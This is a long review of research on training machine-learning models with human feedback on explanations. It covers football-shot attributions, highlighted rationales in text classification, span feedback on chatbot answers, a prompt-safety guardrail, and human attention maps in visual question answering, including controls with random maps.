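In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a model's attributions in order to train a second model, the rejector, to withhold predictions with poor explanations. The first model estimated the probability that a football shot results in a goal. It had learned from 21,337 shots in four European leagues and used five features, such as the distances to the goal and the nearest defender.

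The researchers recruited 175 people online who watched and played football and lived in countries where it is popular. Each person judged 30 of the 1,050 shots, and each shot went to five people. For each shot, they saw a diagram of the players' positions, the model's prediction, and arrows showing how far each feature raised or lowered that prediction. They rated the explanation from 1 to 5 and could tick any features they thought the model had used incorrectly.

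Stradiotti and colleagues removed participants who failed attention checks, gave every explanation the same rating or never flagged a feature. This left 149 people and an average of about 4.3 ratings per explanation. The researchers then dropped every explanation whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25, which removed 332 of the 1,050 explanations (32%) and left 718. An explanation rated 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 would be kept, while one rated 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 would be dropped.

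The filter is fairly lenient. If five people picked their ratings at random, between 35% and 50% of the explanations would pass, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. In fact, 68% passed. People who know football therefore agreed more than they would by chance, but not by a wide margin, even though the model had only five features, all visible in the diagram.

An explanation counted as low-quality if its average rating was below 3, and a feature's score counted as wrong if a majority of participants flagged it. Low-quality explanations had an average of 1.8 wrong scores out of five, and the others had 0.7. This shows that participants' flags and ratings were consistent, but not that either was correct. Stradiotti and colleagues did not compare the flags with the results of the shots. A participant who flagged the goalkeeper's position may have spotted an error in the model,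 or she may have been unaware of a real pattern that the model learned from 21,337 shots.

The rejector learned to predict the overall quality label. Given one good and one poor explanation, it ranked the good one higher 64% of the time, compared with 53% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing. The individual flags served only to generate extra training examples, and nobody tested how well a model could predict them. In tests with simulated judges, the extra examples improved the rejector's performance by about 2%. The researchers report no such comparison for the real participants.

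The flags would also be of limited use in Michiels and colleagues' method, because a flag marks a score as wrong without giving the correct score. Stradiotti and colleagues did not retrain the goal model with the flags, so their study does not show whether doing so would improve it.

### What a simulated expert can and cannot establish

Stradiotti and colleagues also ran their method with simulated judges, and the results depended heavily on how they built the judge. On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, the first simulated judge accepted an explanation only if race and sex both had scores of zero. The final label also required the explanation to do well on two automatic measures, which the rejector received as inputs. The rejector ranked pairs correctly 99% of the time with this judge, but only 70% of the time with a language model as the judge.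 Switching to the language model lowered the result on three of the five data sets and raised it on the other two.

A simulated expert of this kind can show whether a method works when the feedback is good. If a model does not improve even with perfect corrections, there is no reason to spend specialists' time on the method. Simulations can also reveal flaws in the method, such as the false examples that come from correct Shapley values. Because the researcher knows the right answers, she can separate the effect of the feedback from that of the training procedure, which is rarely possible with human experts.

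Few studies have compared simulated people with real ones. *TellOnce* (2026), which concerns programs that write code, checked a simulated user against 790 moments in which five AI researchers had corrected such a program or let it continue. When a researcher had corrected the program, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction 67% of the time. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes more encouraging results for simulations that compare types of explanation. When people performed much better with one type than another, the simulation showed the same gap. But the survey warns that simulations can't yet replace people, partly because they leave out cognitive biases. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) notes that it was unclear whether the results would carry over to real tasks.

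Researchers can make a simulated expert more realistic by giving her an error rate. They can then raise the rate until her feedback stops helping, which shows how accurate the feedback must be, and compare that with the accuracy of real experts. The result also depends on the kind of error. If 100 scores for the same effect have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their average is typically off by only 0.1, but if all 100 are too high by 1, the average is too. Independent errors are the easiest to program, but most of the doctors in Harries's experiments overrated the same cues. A simulation that leaves out such shared errors will make a method look more tolerant of mistakes than it is.

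## Highlighted passages in text classification

Researchers who work with text seldom need a simulated expert, because almost anyone can tell whether a film review is favourable and point to the words that show it. They call those words a rationale. Reviews are an easy case for human attributions because reviewers choose their words to make their opinion clear. If people could not supply useful attributions for reviews, they would be unlikely to do so for mutations.

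### Film reviews with the evidence highlighted

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) introduced the method with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the three researchers highlighted the evidence for the known label in 1,800 of the reviews, marking an average of 8.55 passages per review.

Their model was a support vector machine. It gives each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks a weight and adds up the weights of those that occur in a review. A positive total means a positive review. To make use of the highlights, Zaidan and colleagues created contrast examples, which are copies of a review with one highlighted passage deleted. For each copy, they added a constraint to the training:

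y × (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

Here w·x is the total for the review, w·v is the total for the copy, y is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and μ is the smallest acceptable gap. A positive review must therefore score at least μ higher with the highlighted passage than without it. The training procedure can break a constraint by accepting a penalty, so a few bad highlights do not ruin the model.

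Suppose an annotator highlights "witty script" in a positive review. The weights are 0.10 for "witty" and −0.05 for "script", and μ is 0.2. Deleting the passage lowers the total by only 0.05, so training has to raise the two words' combined weight by 0.15 to reach μ. The highlight gives directional feedback on the two words as a group but doesn't constrain the unmarked words, and the data determine how the weight is split between "witty" and "script".

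With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. That is about a third fewer errors, but only seven or eight more reviews classified correctly.

Highlighting takes time that annotators could spend labelling more reviews. The team timed two of its own members and two paid students, who took 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long to label and highlight as to label alone. If highlighting doubles the time per review, an annotator can label 1,600 reviews or label and highlight 800 in the same time. Accuracy was 88.5% with the 1,600 labelled reviews and 89.3% with the 800 highlighted ones, so highlighting was a slightly better use of time. Highlighting only half of the 800 was better still, because it took less time and gave almost the same accuracy, 89.2%. An annotator who needs 4.5 times as long might do better to skip the highlights.

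Zaidan and colleagues also deleted all the highlighted passages from the training reviews. Accuracy fell significantly, so the passages contained useful evidence. But the team reports no control in which the contrast examples were made by deleting random passages, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right passages.

### Who highlighted, and how closely they agreed

One of the paid students marked five passages per review and the other marked ten. If a single shared word counts as an overlap, the second student's highlights overlapped with 70% of the first student's passages, and the first student's overlapped with 42% of the second's. Of the first student's passages, 91% overlapped with a highlight by at least one of the other three annotators. The students thus differed largely in thoroughness, which the instructions allowed by telling annotators not to go out of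 their way to mark everything.

A few disagreements were about what a passage meant. One researcher marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a positive review, and another marked part of it as evidence for a negative one.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, combined seven datasets with rationales into a benchmark. For six of them, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, to measure how closely people's highlights agreed:

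kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each mark 80% of the words, chance agreement is 68%, so an actual agreement of 84% gives a kappa of 0.5.

| Dataset | Task | Whose highlights were compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive? | Two hired freelancers, each with their joint vote | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages | Three crowd workers, each with the majority | 0.62 |
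| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | The three original annotators, each with the majority | 0.74 |
| MultiRC | Questions about a short text | The benchmark's team with the existing rationales | 0.73 |
| FEVER | Does Wikipedia support a claim? | The benchmark's team with the existing rationales | 0.85 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | The benchmark's team with the existing rationales | 0.62 |
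| Evidence Inference | What did a clinical trial find? | Medical doctors | Not measured |

These values are high, but some of them overstate agreement, because comparing an annotator with a majority that includes her own vote raises kappa. The figure for FEVER comes from only 24 documents.

The doctors are the only domain experts in the table and the only group without an agreement figure. DeYoung and colleagues expected them to agree closely because of their expertise, but never had two doctors mark the same article. That expectation can be wrong, since the Irish GPs disagreed widely.

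### Running a model on the highlights alone

The benchmark also introduced scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two tests that run a model on the highlights alone and on the text without them. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* uses a version that keeps both scores between 0 and 1:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlights only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without highlights))

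In each case, p is the probability of the label that the model predicts from the full text. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive from the full text, 0.80 from the highlights alone, and 0.60 from the text without the highlights. Sufficiency is then 1 − (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.85, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

Even an empty rationale, which highlights nothing, gets a sufficiency score. In the example, that score is 0.55 if the model gives an empty text a 0.50 probability of being positive. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* therefore rescales sufficiency so that an empty rationale gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The example's sufficiency of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 0.67. The correction matters most for a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. A harmless comment has nothing to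 highlight, but the model classifies an empty text as harmless anyway, so one such empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.97.

On five of the six datasets, human rationales scored lower on sufficiency with RoBERTa, a neural language model, than with logistic regression or a random forest, although RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all six. Their comprehensiveness scores were higher with RoBERTa, between 0.3 and 0.5, than with the simple models, where they were very low. The highlights were the same for every model, so neither score can measure only the annotator's accuracy.

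A rationale that convinces a reader can be insufficient for a model because the reader fills in what is missing. One annotator highlighted evidence that the album *No Way Out* appeared in 1997 but left out the title. A person who has just read the article knows which album "it" refers to, but a model that receives only the highlights cannot identify the album, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another example, the annotator marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other to show that the sentences contradict each other. The rationale was good, but its sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned that nobody can do both at once.

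The missing words also make the text unlike the training data. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, measured this effect by giving BERT, another neural language model, only the human highlights. They compared a BERT trained on full texts with one trained on both full texts and highlights.

Without the extra training, accuracy was higher on the highlights than on the full text for MultiRC (74% versus 68%), about the same for FEVER, and lower for e-SNLI (74% versus 90%). With the extra training, accuracy was higher on the highlights for all three datasets, and close to 100% for e-SNLI.

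That last result is inflated because the e-SNLI annotators had to follow different rules for different labels. If the second sentence contradicted the first, they had to highlight words in both. If it neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, they could highlight words only in the second. A model can therefore learn to infer the label from where the highlights are. Carton and colleagues conclude that the true value of a set of rationales lies somewhere between the results of the two tests.

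### Missed words and extra words

Carton and colleagues then deliberately damaged the MultiRC highlights. The highlights stayed more useful than the full text until they had lost about 40% of their words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words left most of this advantage intact. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the highlights had to keep more than 90% of their words to be worth using.

Several useless cues together did serious harm in the arithmetic of equal weights because an equal-weight score has to count every cue. BERT, by contrast, can give an irrelevant word little influence, but it cannot recover a missing one. Omissions are also especially harmful in MultiRC because each question requires information from several sentences. However, Carton and colleagues removed words at random, whereas a careless annotator is more likely to miss whole sentences.

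Some undamaged rationales caused the model to make errors. Given only the highlights, it answered 26% of the MultiRC questions wrongly, and it would have answered 27% of these correctly from the full text. The highlights therefore introduced errors in about 7% of all answers and corrected about 13%, which explains the net gain of six points.

To use rationales in training, Carton and colleagues started from a standard design with two parts. The first part learns to select the words that people highlighted, and the second predicts the label from the selected words only. They tried four changes:

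- penalising the model more for missing a highlighted word than for selecting an extra one
- selecting whole sentences
- tagging the other words as unimportant instead of hiding them
- ignoring rationales from which the model could not predict the right label

| Dataset | Accuracy with labels only | Standard training on rationales | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
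| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The standard design made two of the three models worse, although the same rationales later helped. That first result could have been mistaken for a sign of poor annotation. Penalizing missed words more heavily helped most across the datasets. The best MultiRC model selected 78% of the highlighted words, but only 45% of the words it selected were highlighted. Ignoring the unhelpful rationales didn't help and lowered accuracy on two datasets, possibly because it left less training data.

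The gains are for the best of 72 versions on MultiRC and FEVER and the best of 36 on e-SNLI, so they may be partly luck. The e-SNLI gain could be due to chance alone (p = 0.1).

The highlights-only test correctly predicted that MultiRC would gain most, but three datasets are too few to establish a rule. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) looked for a rule across 14 tasks from six datasets, using four language models. During training, they penalised differences between the human highlights and the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's representation of the text.

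The rationales raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of task and model, about as often as expected by chance. Only ten of these improvements were consistent across training runs. Sufficiency did not reliably predict where the rationales would help. The strongest correlation, for BERT, was −0.49 across six tasks, which could easily arise by chance (p = 0.33). On individual texts, the models tended to do better when the highlights were less sufficient. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the sufficiency score mostly reflects how the rest of the text interacts with the highlights.

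They did find further evidence that omissions harm performance. In a dataset of hateful posts, each highlighted by several people, training mostly worked better with every word that anyone had marked than with only the words that everyone had marked. When annotators disagree, it may therefore be better to combine their highlights than to keep only what they share. This applies to models that can ignore a useless word, but hardly to a method like the one for citations, which forces every marked word to have a positive weight.

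### Film reviews as training for other reviews

All these tests used texts from the same source as the training data, where spurious features, such as the name of a popular director, still predict the label. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) tested whether rationales help more when the test data come from a different source.

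They trained the sentiment models on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan's team had highlighted, and tested them on 300 others from the same collection and on five other sources: film reviews edited to reverse their verdict, short film-review snippets, Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. For natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it), they trained on 6,318 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and used four other test sets.

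They compared two ways of using the highlights. In classify-and-extract, one model learns to predict both the label and the highlights. In extract-then-classify, one model picks out words and another predicts the label from those words alone. The table gives averages over five training runs, with the other sources averaged together. The sentiment figures are accuracies, and the inference figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

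| Task and model | Test data | Labels only | Classify-and-extract | Extract-then-classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Same source | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| | Other sources | 80.5 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Sentiment, ELECTRA | Same source | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| | Other sources | 76.8 | 80.1 | 82.9 |
| Inference, BERT | Same source | 88.7 | 89.8 | 77.7 |
| | Other sources | 70.3 | 71.1 | 66.2 |
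| Inference, ELECTRA | Same source | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| | Other sources | 85.7 | 82.7 | 76.2 |

Katakkar and colleagues conclude that for sentiment classification, rationales bring large gains on data from other sources but make little difference on familiar data. The results for ELECTRA, a language model similar to BERT, fit this conclusion well, but BERT itself gained more on familiar reviews (about four points on average) than elsewhere (less than three).

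The results behind these averages also vary widely by source. With extract-then-classify, ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp rose from 79.0% to 94.7% and BERT's on Amazon from 78.1% to 92.3%, but both models did slightly worse on tweets. Hiding the unselected words probably helps with reviews because many of those words describe the product or the place.

Katakkar and colleagues also repeated the 2007 method, with contrast examples and a support vector machine. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 79.1% on familiar reviews and from 51% to 65% on average elsewhere. Both starting points were weak, which left a lot of room for improvement. An accuracy of 51% is no better than guessing, and Zaidan and colleagues had reached 86.9% with only 800 reviews and no highlights. They had tuned the method's three constants, whereas Katakkar and colleagues set them to 1.

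The best evidence that people highlight the right words comes from an earlier experiment that Katakkar and colleagues describe. When researchers randomly replaced some of the highlighted words in the training texts, accuracy fell on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but replacing some of the other words often improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. One would expect this result if the annotators left spurious features unmarked.

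Highlighting a small share of the training data was again enough to improve accuracy. With highlights for 25% of the training reviews, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 85.3%, compared with 78.1% without highlights and 83.5% with highlights for every review. On tweets, the accuracies were 77.8%, 70.6% and 73.2%, respectively. More correct information should not make a model worse, and Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the two training goals were better balanced at 25%.

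Rationales did not clearly improve natural language inference, and extract-then-classify considerably reduced performance on most of the test sets. Katakkar and colleagues point out that annotators marked 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but 80% of those in the inference data. "Amazing" usually signals praise, whereas "dog" can support entailment in one pair and contradiction in another. Part of the gap between 21% and 80% must come from annotators highlighting more of each text in e-SNLI (about 25%) than in the film reviews (11%).

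A deeper problem may be that highlights cannot show how words relate to each other. An annotator can mark "sits" and "laying", but not that one excludes the other. The models may also have learned a bad shortcut from the highlights. The highlighted words in the two sentences overlapped much more when the second sentence followed from the first than when it contradicted it, so a model could learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

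In one test, Kamp and colleagues also had the models recognise arguments on topics absent from the training set. Rationales raised BERT's F1 score by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. None of the other three models gained reliably in either case.

### Passages that people like or dislike in an AI's answer

Chatbot developers usually collect feedback by asking a person to pick the better of two answers to the same question. This does not show which parts of an answer were good or bad. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues also asked people to mark those parts. This is directional feedback in which the words of the answer are the features and its quality is the prediction.

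Four annotators read pairs of answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to demanding questions about a document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "it's too wordy", and chose the better answer. On average they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. The whole task took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than just choosing the better answer. The increase was far smaller than for film reviews, probably because comparing two long answers already takes so much time.

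The same language model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time. The researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. They compared the resulting models on 40 new questions, using human judges' choices to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess.

| What the model learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| People's choices between two answers | 1465 |
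| A rewrite of the first disliked passage | 1525 |
| A rewrite of all disliked passages | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1634 |

The gap of 169 points between the last model and the one trained on choices means judges should prefer its answers about 73% of the time. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 263 comparisons, and its 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 81%. An automatic judge, which made 2,898 comparisons, put the gap at 253 points.

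The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this is not a problem, because if an answer has ten faults and each annotator lists a different five, they can all be right, and fixing any of the faults improves the answer. Low agreement on passages is therefore weak evidence that the annotators are inaccurate.

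But the higher rating is also weak evidence for the highlights. The language model might have improved its answers just by trying again, and the researchers did not have it rewrite answers without highlights or with random ones. They also did not test whether a language model could supply the highlights itself. *Text2Grad* (2025) describes a training method that uses highlights from a language model. GPT-4o critiqued each summary in a set and marked up to two good and two poor phrases in it.

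### Word labels written by a language model

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, likewise replaced human annotators with a language model and compared the result with training on labels alone. Their guardrail is a small model that learns to classify each request to a chatbot as safe or unsafe and to mark the words responsible, much like classify-and-extract.

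GPT-4o-mini supplied the word labels. Language models' answers tend to follow the assumption in a question, so Islam and Surdeanu asked the model about each request twice, once why it was safe and once why it was unsafe. They kept the answers only if both matched the known label, and marked only the words listed in both. For a request about hacking into an account and stealing personal data, only one answer listed "account", so they left the word unmarked.

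This procedure produced word labels for 66% of the requests in one dataset, 67% in another and 86% in a third. It avoids extra words but misses some, which may be the wrong choice if missing a word does more harm than including an extra one. Keeping every word that appeared in either answer might have worked better.

The researchers trained guardrails of two sizes on each of the three datasets and tested each guardrail on all three. On the dataset a guardrail was trained on, word labels changed the F1 score by −7.9 to +4.1 points, averaging −0.7. On the other datasets, they raised it in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 2.8 points on average. The largest gain was from 57.1 to 67.6. Katakkar and colleagues found the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data with ELECTRA, but in this study no person had highlighted anything.

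The guardrail's training also included extra terms that the comparison model lacked, so some of the gain may not come from the word labels. However, in the case with the largest gain, a single run without those terms still scored 67.7.

To check the labels, one human expert marked the unsafe words in 50 requests from each dataset. The kappa between the expert and GPT-4o-mini was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.44 on the three datasets. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends, for example when GPT-4o-mini marked "kill" and the expert marked "kill someone". Islam and Surdeanu did not train a guardrail on human highlights, so it remains open whether those would have been better than GPT-4o-mini's.

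## Human attention maps in visual question answering, and the test with random maps

Zaidan and colleagues' film-review study had no random-feedback control, but researchers have run one for visual question answering (VQA). In VQA, a model receives a photograph and a question such as "What color are the bananas?" A model can often answer this question without using the photograph, because most bananas in the training photographs are yellow. To discourage this, several teams trained models to rely on the parts of each image that people had found useful.

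### Sharpening a blurred photograph

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected human attention maps from about 800 online workers. Each worker saw a blurred photograph with a question and dragged the mouse to sharpen the regions needed to answer it. The sharpened regions form the map. The dataset, VQA-HAT, covers almost 60,000 question-image pairs.

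The researchers tried three versions of the task and then asked other people to answer the questions from the sharpened images.

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred image, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, original image, question and answer | 71.2% |
| (Second group saw the original image) | 80.0% |

Workers who did not know the answer sometimes stopped too early, for example after finding two of three players. With maps from the second version, people answered the questions nearly as well as with the full photograph. The maps therefore pass a sufficiency test that uses people in place of a model. The test cannot show that everything on a map is relevant, because any larger map would pass too.

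To measure how well people agreed, Das and colleagues collected three maps per question for part of the data, ranked the cells of a 14 × 14 grid by how much each person had sharpened them, and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.62. But a map that marks the centre of every image had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps, so some of the agreement arises only because people tend to ask about whatever is in the middle. The attention weights of the VQA models of the time had a correlation of about 0.26 with the human maps.

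### A benchmark that changes the usual answers

If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in both the training and the test data, a model that always answers "tennis" will look better than it is. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues therefore rearranged two existing datasets into a benchmark called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017). They grouped questions by opening words and answer, and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. In one version, "tennis" is the most common answer to "what sport" questions in the training set, and "skiing" is the most common in the test set.

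A baseline that always gives the most popular training answer scores 32% on the ordinary version of the second dataset, VQA v2, and 9% on its VQA-CP version. Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model at the time, fell from 52% to 25%. Both sets contain the same kind of photographs, so a model that had learned to recognise a black dog should still recognise one.

A model that uses the image better should therefore do better on VQA-CP, but so should one that uses the image no better than before and merely relies less on the usual answers.

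### Pushing a model towards the maps

The two best-known methods for using the maps both start from a model called UpDn. An object detector picks out up to 36 regions of the image and describes each with a list of numbers. UpDn combines these lists with the question to score the possible answers.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, first turn each human map into a score for every region:

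human score = average inside the region / (average inside + average outside)

If the map's average intensity is 0.6 inside a region and 0.2 outside it, the region scores 0.75. The model's own score for the region is its sensitivity, which is how much the correct answer's score changes when the region's description changes slightly. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) penalizes the model for each pair of regions whose sensitivities are in the opposite order from their map scores. Suppose the question is whether a boy hit a ball. If the ball has a higher map score than the fence, but the model's sensitivities are 0.1 for the ball and 0.3 for the fence, HINT adds the difference, 0.2, to the training loss.

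HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7% using human attention maps for about 6% of the data. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still low.

*Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) introduced SCR, which needs only a set of six regions that probably matter, not a full ranking. SCR requires at least one of these regions to influence the correct answer more than any region outside the set does. It then penalises the model if that region supports a wrong answer more than the right one. For instance, if bedrooms are common in the training data, a model may call a bathroom a bedroom even while relying on the sink. SCR would then lower the sink's influence on the answer "bedroom".

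| Source of the six regions | Accuracy on VQA-CP |
|---|---|
| No SCR | 39.7% |
| Nouns in the question and answer, matched by a program | 48.5% |
| Human attention maps | 49.2% |
| People's written explanations | 49.5% |

A program that used no human feedback thus achieved 8.8 of the 9.8 points, although its sets contained only a little over half the objects in the human sets. Wu and Mooney presented this as an advantage because it saves the cost of annotation, but it was also an early sign that the human feedback contributed little.

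### Training on inverted and random maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the choice of regions mattered. They trained HINT and SCR on human feedback, which was attention maps for HINT and written explanations for SCR, and also on inverted and random feedback. Inverting replaces each human score s with 1 − s, so the regions people scored lowest rank highest. For the random versions, they drew each region's score from between 0 and 1, either once or again in every pass through the data.

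The table shows averages over five training runs. In the last column, the usual answers are the same in training and testing.

| Training | VQA-CP, training data | VQA-CP, test data | VQA v2, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random (drawn once) | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
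| SCR, human | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random (drawn once) | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Penalty that uses no maps | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

On the VQA-CP test data, models that learned to rely on the wrong regions did as well as those that learned to rely on the right ones. Models trained with new random scores in every pass did equally well.

Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the small differences could be due to chance. They divided test questions into 5,000 subsets, calculated each model's accuracy on every subset and compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of results to have different variances. Every version of HINT and SCR differed significantly from UpDn alone. Within each method, no version differed significantly from another (all p-values were at least 0.3).

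VQA-CP has about 220,000 test questions, and by a rough calculation the significance test would have detected a difference of about 0.3 points. So although the non-significant result does not prove that the models are equally good, any overall benefit from the human maps was tiny compared with the gain of eight points. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human maps and each of the inverted and random versions were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of questions. For HINT with human maps and UpDn alone, the figure was 84%.

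### Forgetting the usual answers

Shrestha and colleagues propose that the penalties make the model rely less on how common each answer was in training. Most of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where "no" is the more common answer in the training data and "yes" in the test data. UpDn alone got 41% of these right, which is worse than chance. HINT got 65% with human maps and 67% with random ones. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, HINT with human maps raised accuracy only from 47.2% to 47.5%.

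Suppose "no" is four times as common as "yes" in training, and the photograph alone makes "yes" twice as likely as "no". The combined odds of "yes" are 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so the model answers "no". If a penalty disrupts training until the model treats both answers as equally common, the odds become 2 and it answers "yes". The model has learned nothing new about photographs, but it will do better on data where "yes" is the more common answer and worse where "no" is.

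The fall in training accuracy and the loss of three to five points on VQA v2 both fit this account. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that relied on the relevant regions would improve on both training and test data. This seems too strict, because the usual answers help to predict the training data, and a model that stops using them should lose some training accuracy even if it relies on the relevant regions.

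Their last experiment is better evidence. They added a penalty that treats every possible answer as wrong, whatever the image or question:

loss = loss against the true answer + λ × loss against "all answers are wrong"

Applied to just 1% of the training data, this penalty raised test accuracy to 48.9% without any maps.

The reason the penalty works is less clear. If λ is 1 and the penalty applies to every example, a fully flexible model minimizes its loss by halving the score of every answer, which leaves the top answer unchanged. The gain must therefore depend on how training proceeds before the model reaches that point, and the researchers stopped training after eight passes. Forgetting is a plausible description of the result, but nobody has derived it from the penalty.

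### What the human maps still contributed

The gain on VQA-CP was not evidence that the human maps were accurate or that the models used them. But people could answer the questions from the sharpened regions almost as well as from the full photographs, so the maps did contain useful information, and HINT and SCR failed to get much of it into the models.

Shrestha and colleagues measured this failure directly. They counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the highest sensitivity was among the three that the human feedback ranked highest. After training on human feedback, 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded. Both figures are higher than those for the inverted and random versions, and higher than the roughly 8% expected from choosing one of 36 regions at random. The models had learned something from the maps, but most of their correct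 answers were still not properly grounded.

The equal overall scores also hide some differences between types of question. The table shows SCR's results on the VQA-CP test data.

| Training | Yes-or-no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| SCR, human | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, inverted | 73.4% | 11.5% | 46.4% |
| SCR, random (drawn once) | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |

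Random feedback did better on yes-or-no questions, where forgetting helps, and human feedback did better by almost three points on the "other" questions, where a model has to identify something in the image. These differences cancel out in the total. HINT with human maps also scored 1.8 points more than HINT with random maps on VQA v2, where forgetting hurts, though SCR showed no such gap. Shrestha and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. Even if they are real, they may mainly mean that random feedback does harm, because human feedback improved accuracy on the "other" questions by less than a point over UpDn alone.

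### Four demands on the model

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replied with a method whose gains disappear when the maps are random. It divides the regions of each image into important and unimportant ones and adds four terms to the usual training loss. For the question "What is the man eating?", for example, the man and his banana are important but the wall is not.

- Sufficiency: with the wall hidden, the model should still answer "banana".
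- Uncertainty: with the man and the banana hidden, the model should give every possible answer the same probability.
- Alignment: the model's sensitivities should be proportional to the human scores, as measured by cosine similarity.
- Invariance: the model's sensitivity to the wall should be zero, a penalty that researchers also use with image classifiers.

HINT and SCR act only on sensitivities, which describe how the model responds to very small changes, whereas the first two terms act on the model's answers when whole regions are removed.

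The researchers used three datasets, and only VQA-HAT has maps drawn by people. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and in GQA a program derives the relevant objects from the question. Each dataset has one test set with the same mix of questions and answers as the training data and one with a shifted mix. The table gives UpDn's accuracy in percent, with the result on the shifted test set second. "Random hiding" is a version of the sufficiency term that hides different regions each time, so it needs no maps.

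| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Random hiding | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| HINT's loss | 71.3 / 38.0 | 51.4 / 32.0 | 36.9 / 27.4 |
| SCR's loss | 71.5 / 37.3 | 51.5 / 31.6 | 37.2 / 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random maps | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

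HINT and SCR brought no significant improvement here. The forgetting account predicts this result on VQA-HAT, because Ying and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions that had supplied most of the gain on VQA-CP. In all six tests, VisFIS did better than the best method that used no maps.

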